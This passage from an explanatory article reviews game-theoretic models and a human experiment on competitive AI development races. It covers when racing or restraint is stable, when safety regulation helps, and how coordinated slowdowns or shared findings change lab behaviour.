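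*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits. Only racing is stable when the danger from outrunning safety research is low, only a restrained pace is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a company can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result, because the companies can now react to each other. That assumption is more realistic for AI companies, which release a series of models over many years.

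### When rules would help

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in *To regulate or not* that regulating carelessness in a competitive race helps only under some conditions. They simulated a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Careless developers work v times as fast as careful ones, but face a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains.

When the main prize can be won soon, two careless developers do better on average than two careful ones if p is below 1 − 1/v. But carelessness spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3v), because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, everyone would gain from a rule that enforced safety. Above 78 percent, developers are careful without a rule, and below 33 percent,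 a rule would only slow them down. Regulation helps over a wider range of p when more than two developers compete in each race.

Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' own payoffs, which is a serious limitation. A 30 percent risk may be worth taking if the worst outcome is a lost investment, but not if people outside the race could die. Han and colleagues also left the effect of rhetoric and framing to future work.

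*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a voluntary slowdown with a common rule. In its model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts at everything. A rule limiting research at all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions and not forecasts.

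The comparisons between policies are more useful. In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was a slowdown of this kind. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race in the model, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

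Gan also found that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their technical findings at once. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two equally capable teams with any enmity take no precautions. The results differ because laboratories that share everything cannot get ahead by rushing.

### An experiment with people

All these results depend on assumptions about how people respond to competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game where each player repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

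Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of a player's choice was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the follower does in the 2013 model, but this result was statistically weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

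This offers some support for the idea that beliefs about a rival affect caution. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the setbacks hit only the player who took the risk. The researchers also did not vary how they described the rival, which a test of race framing would require.
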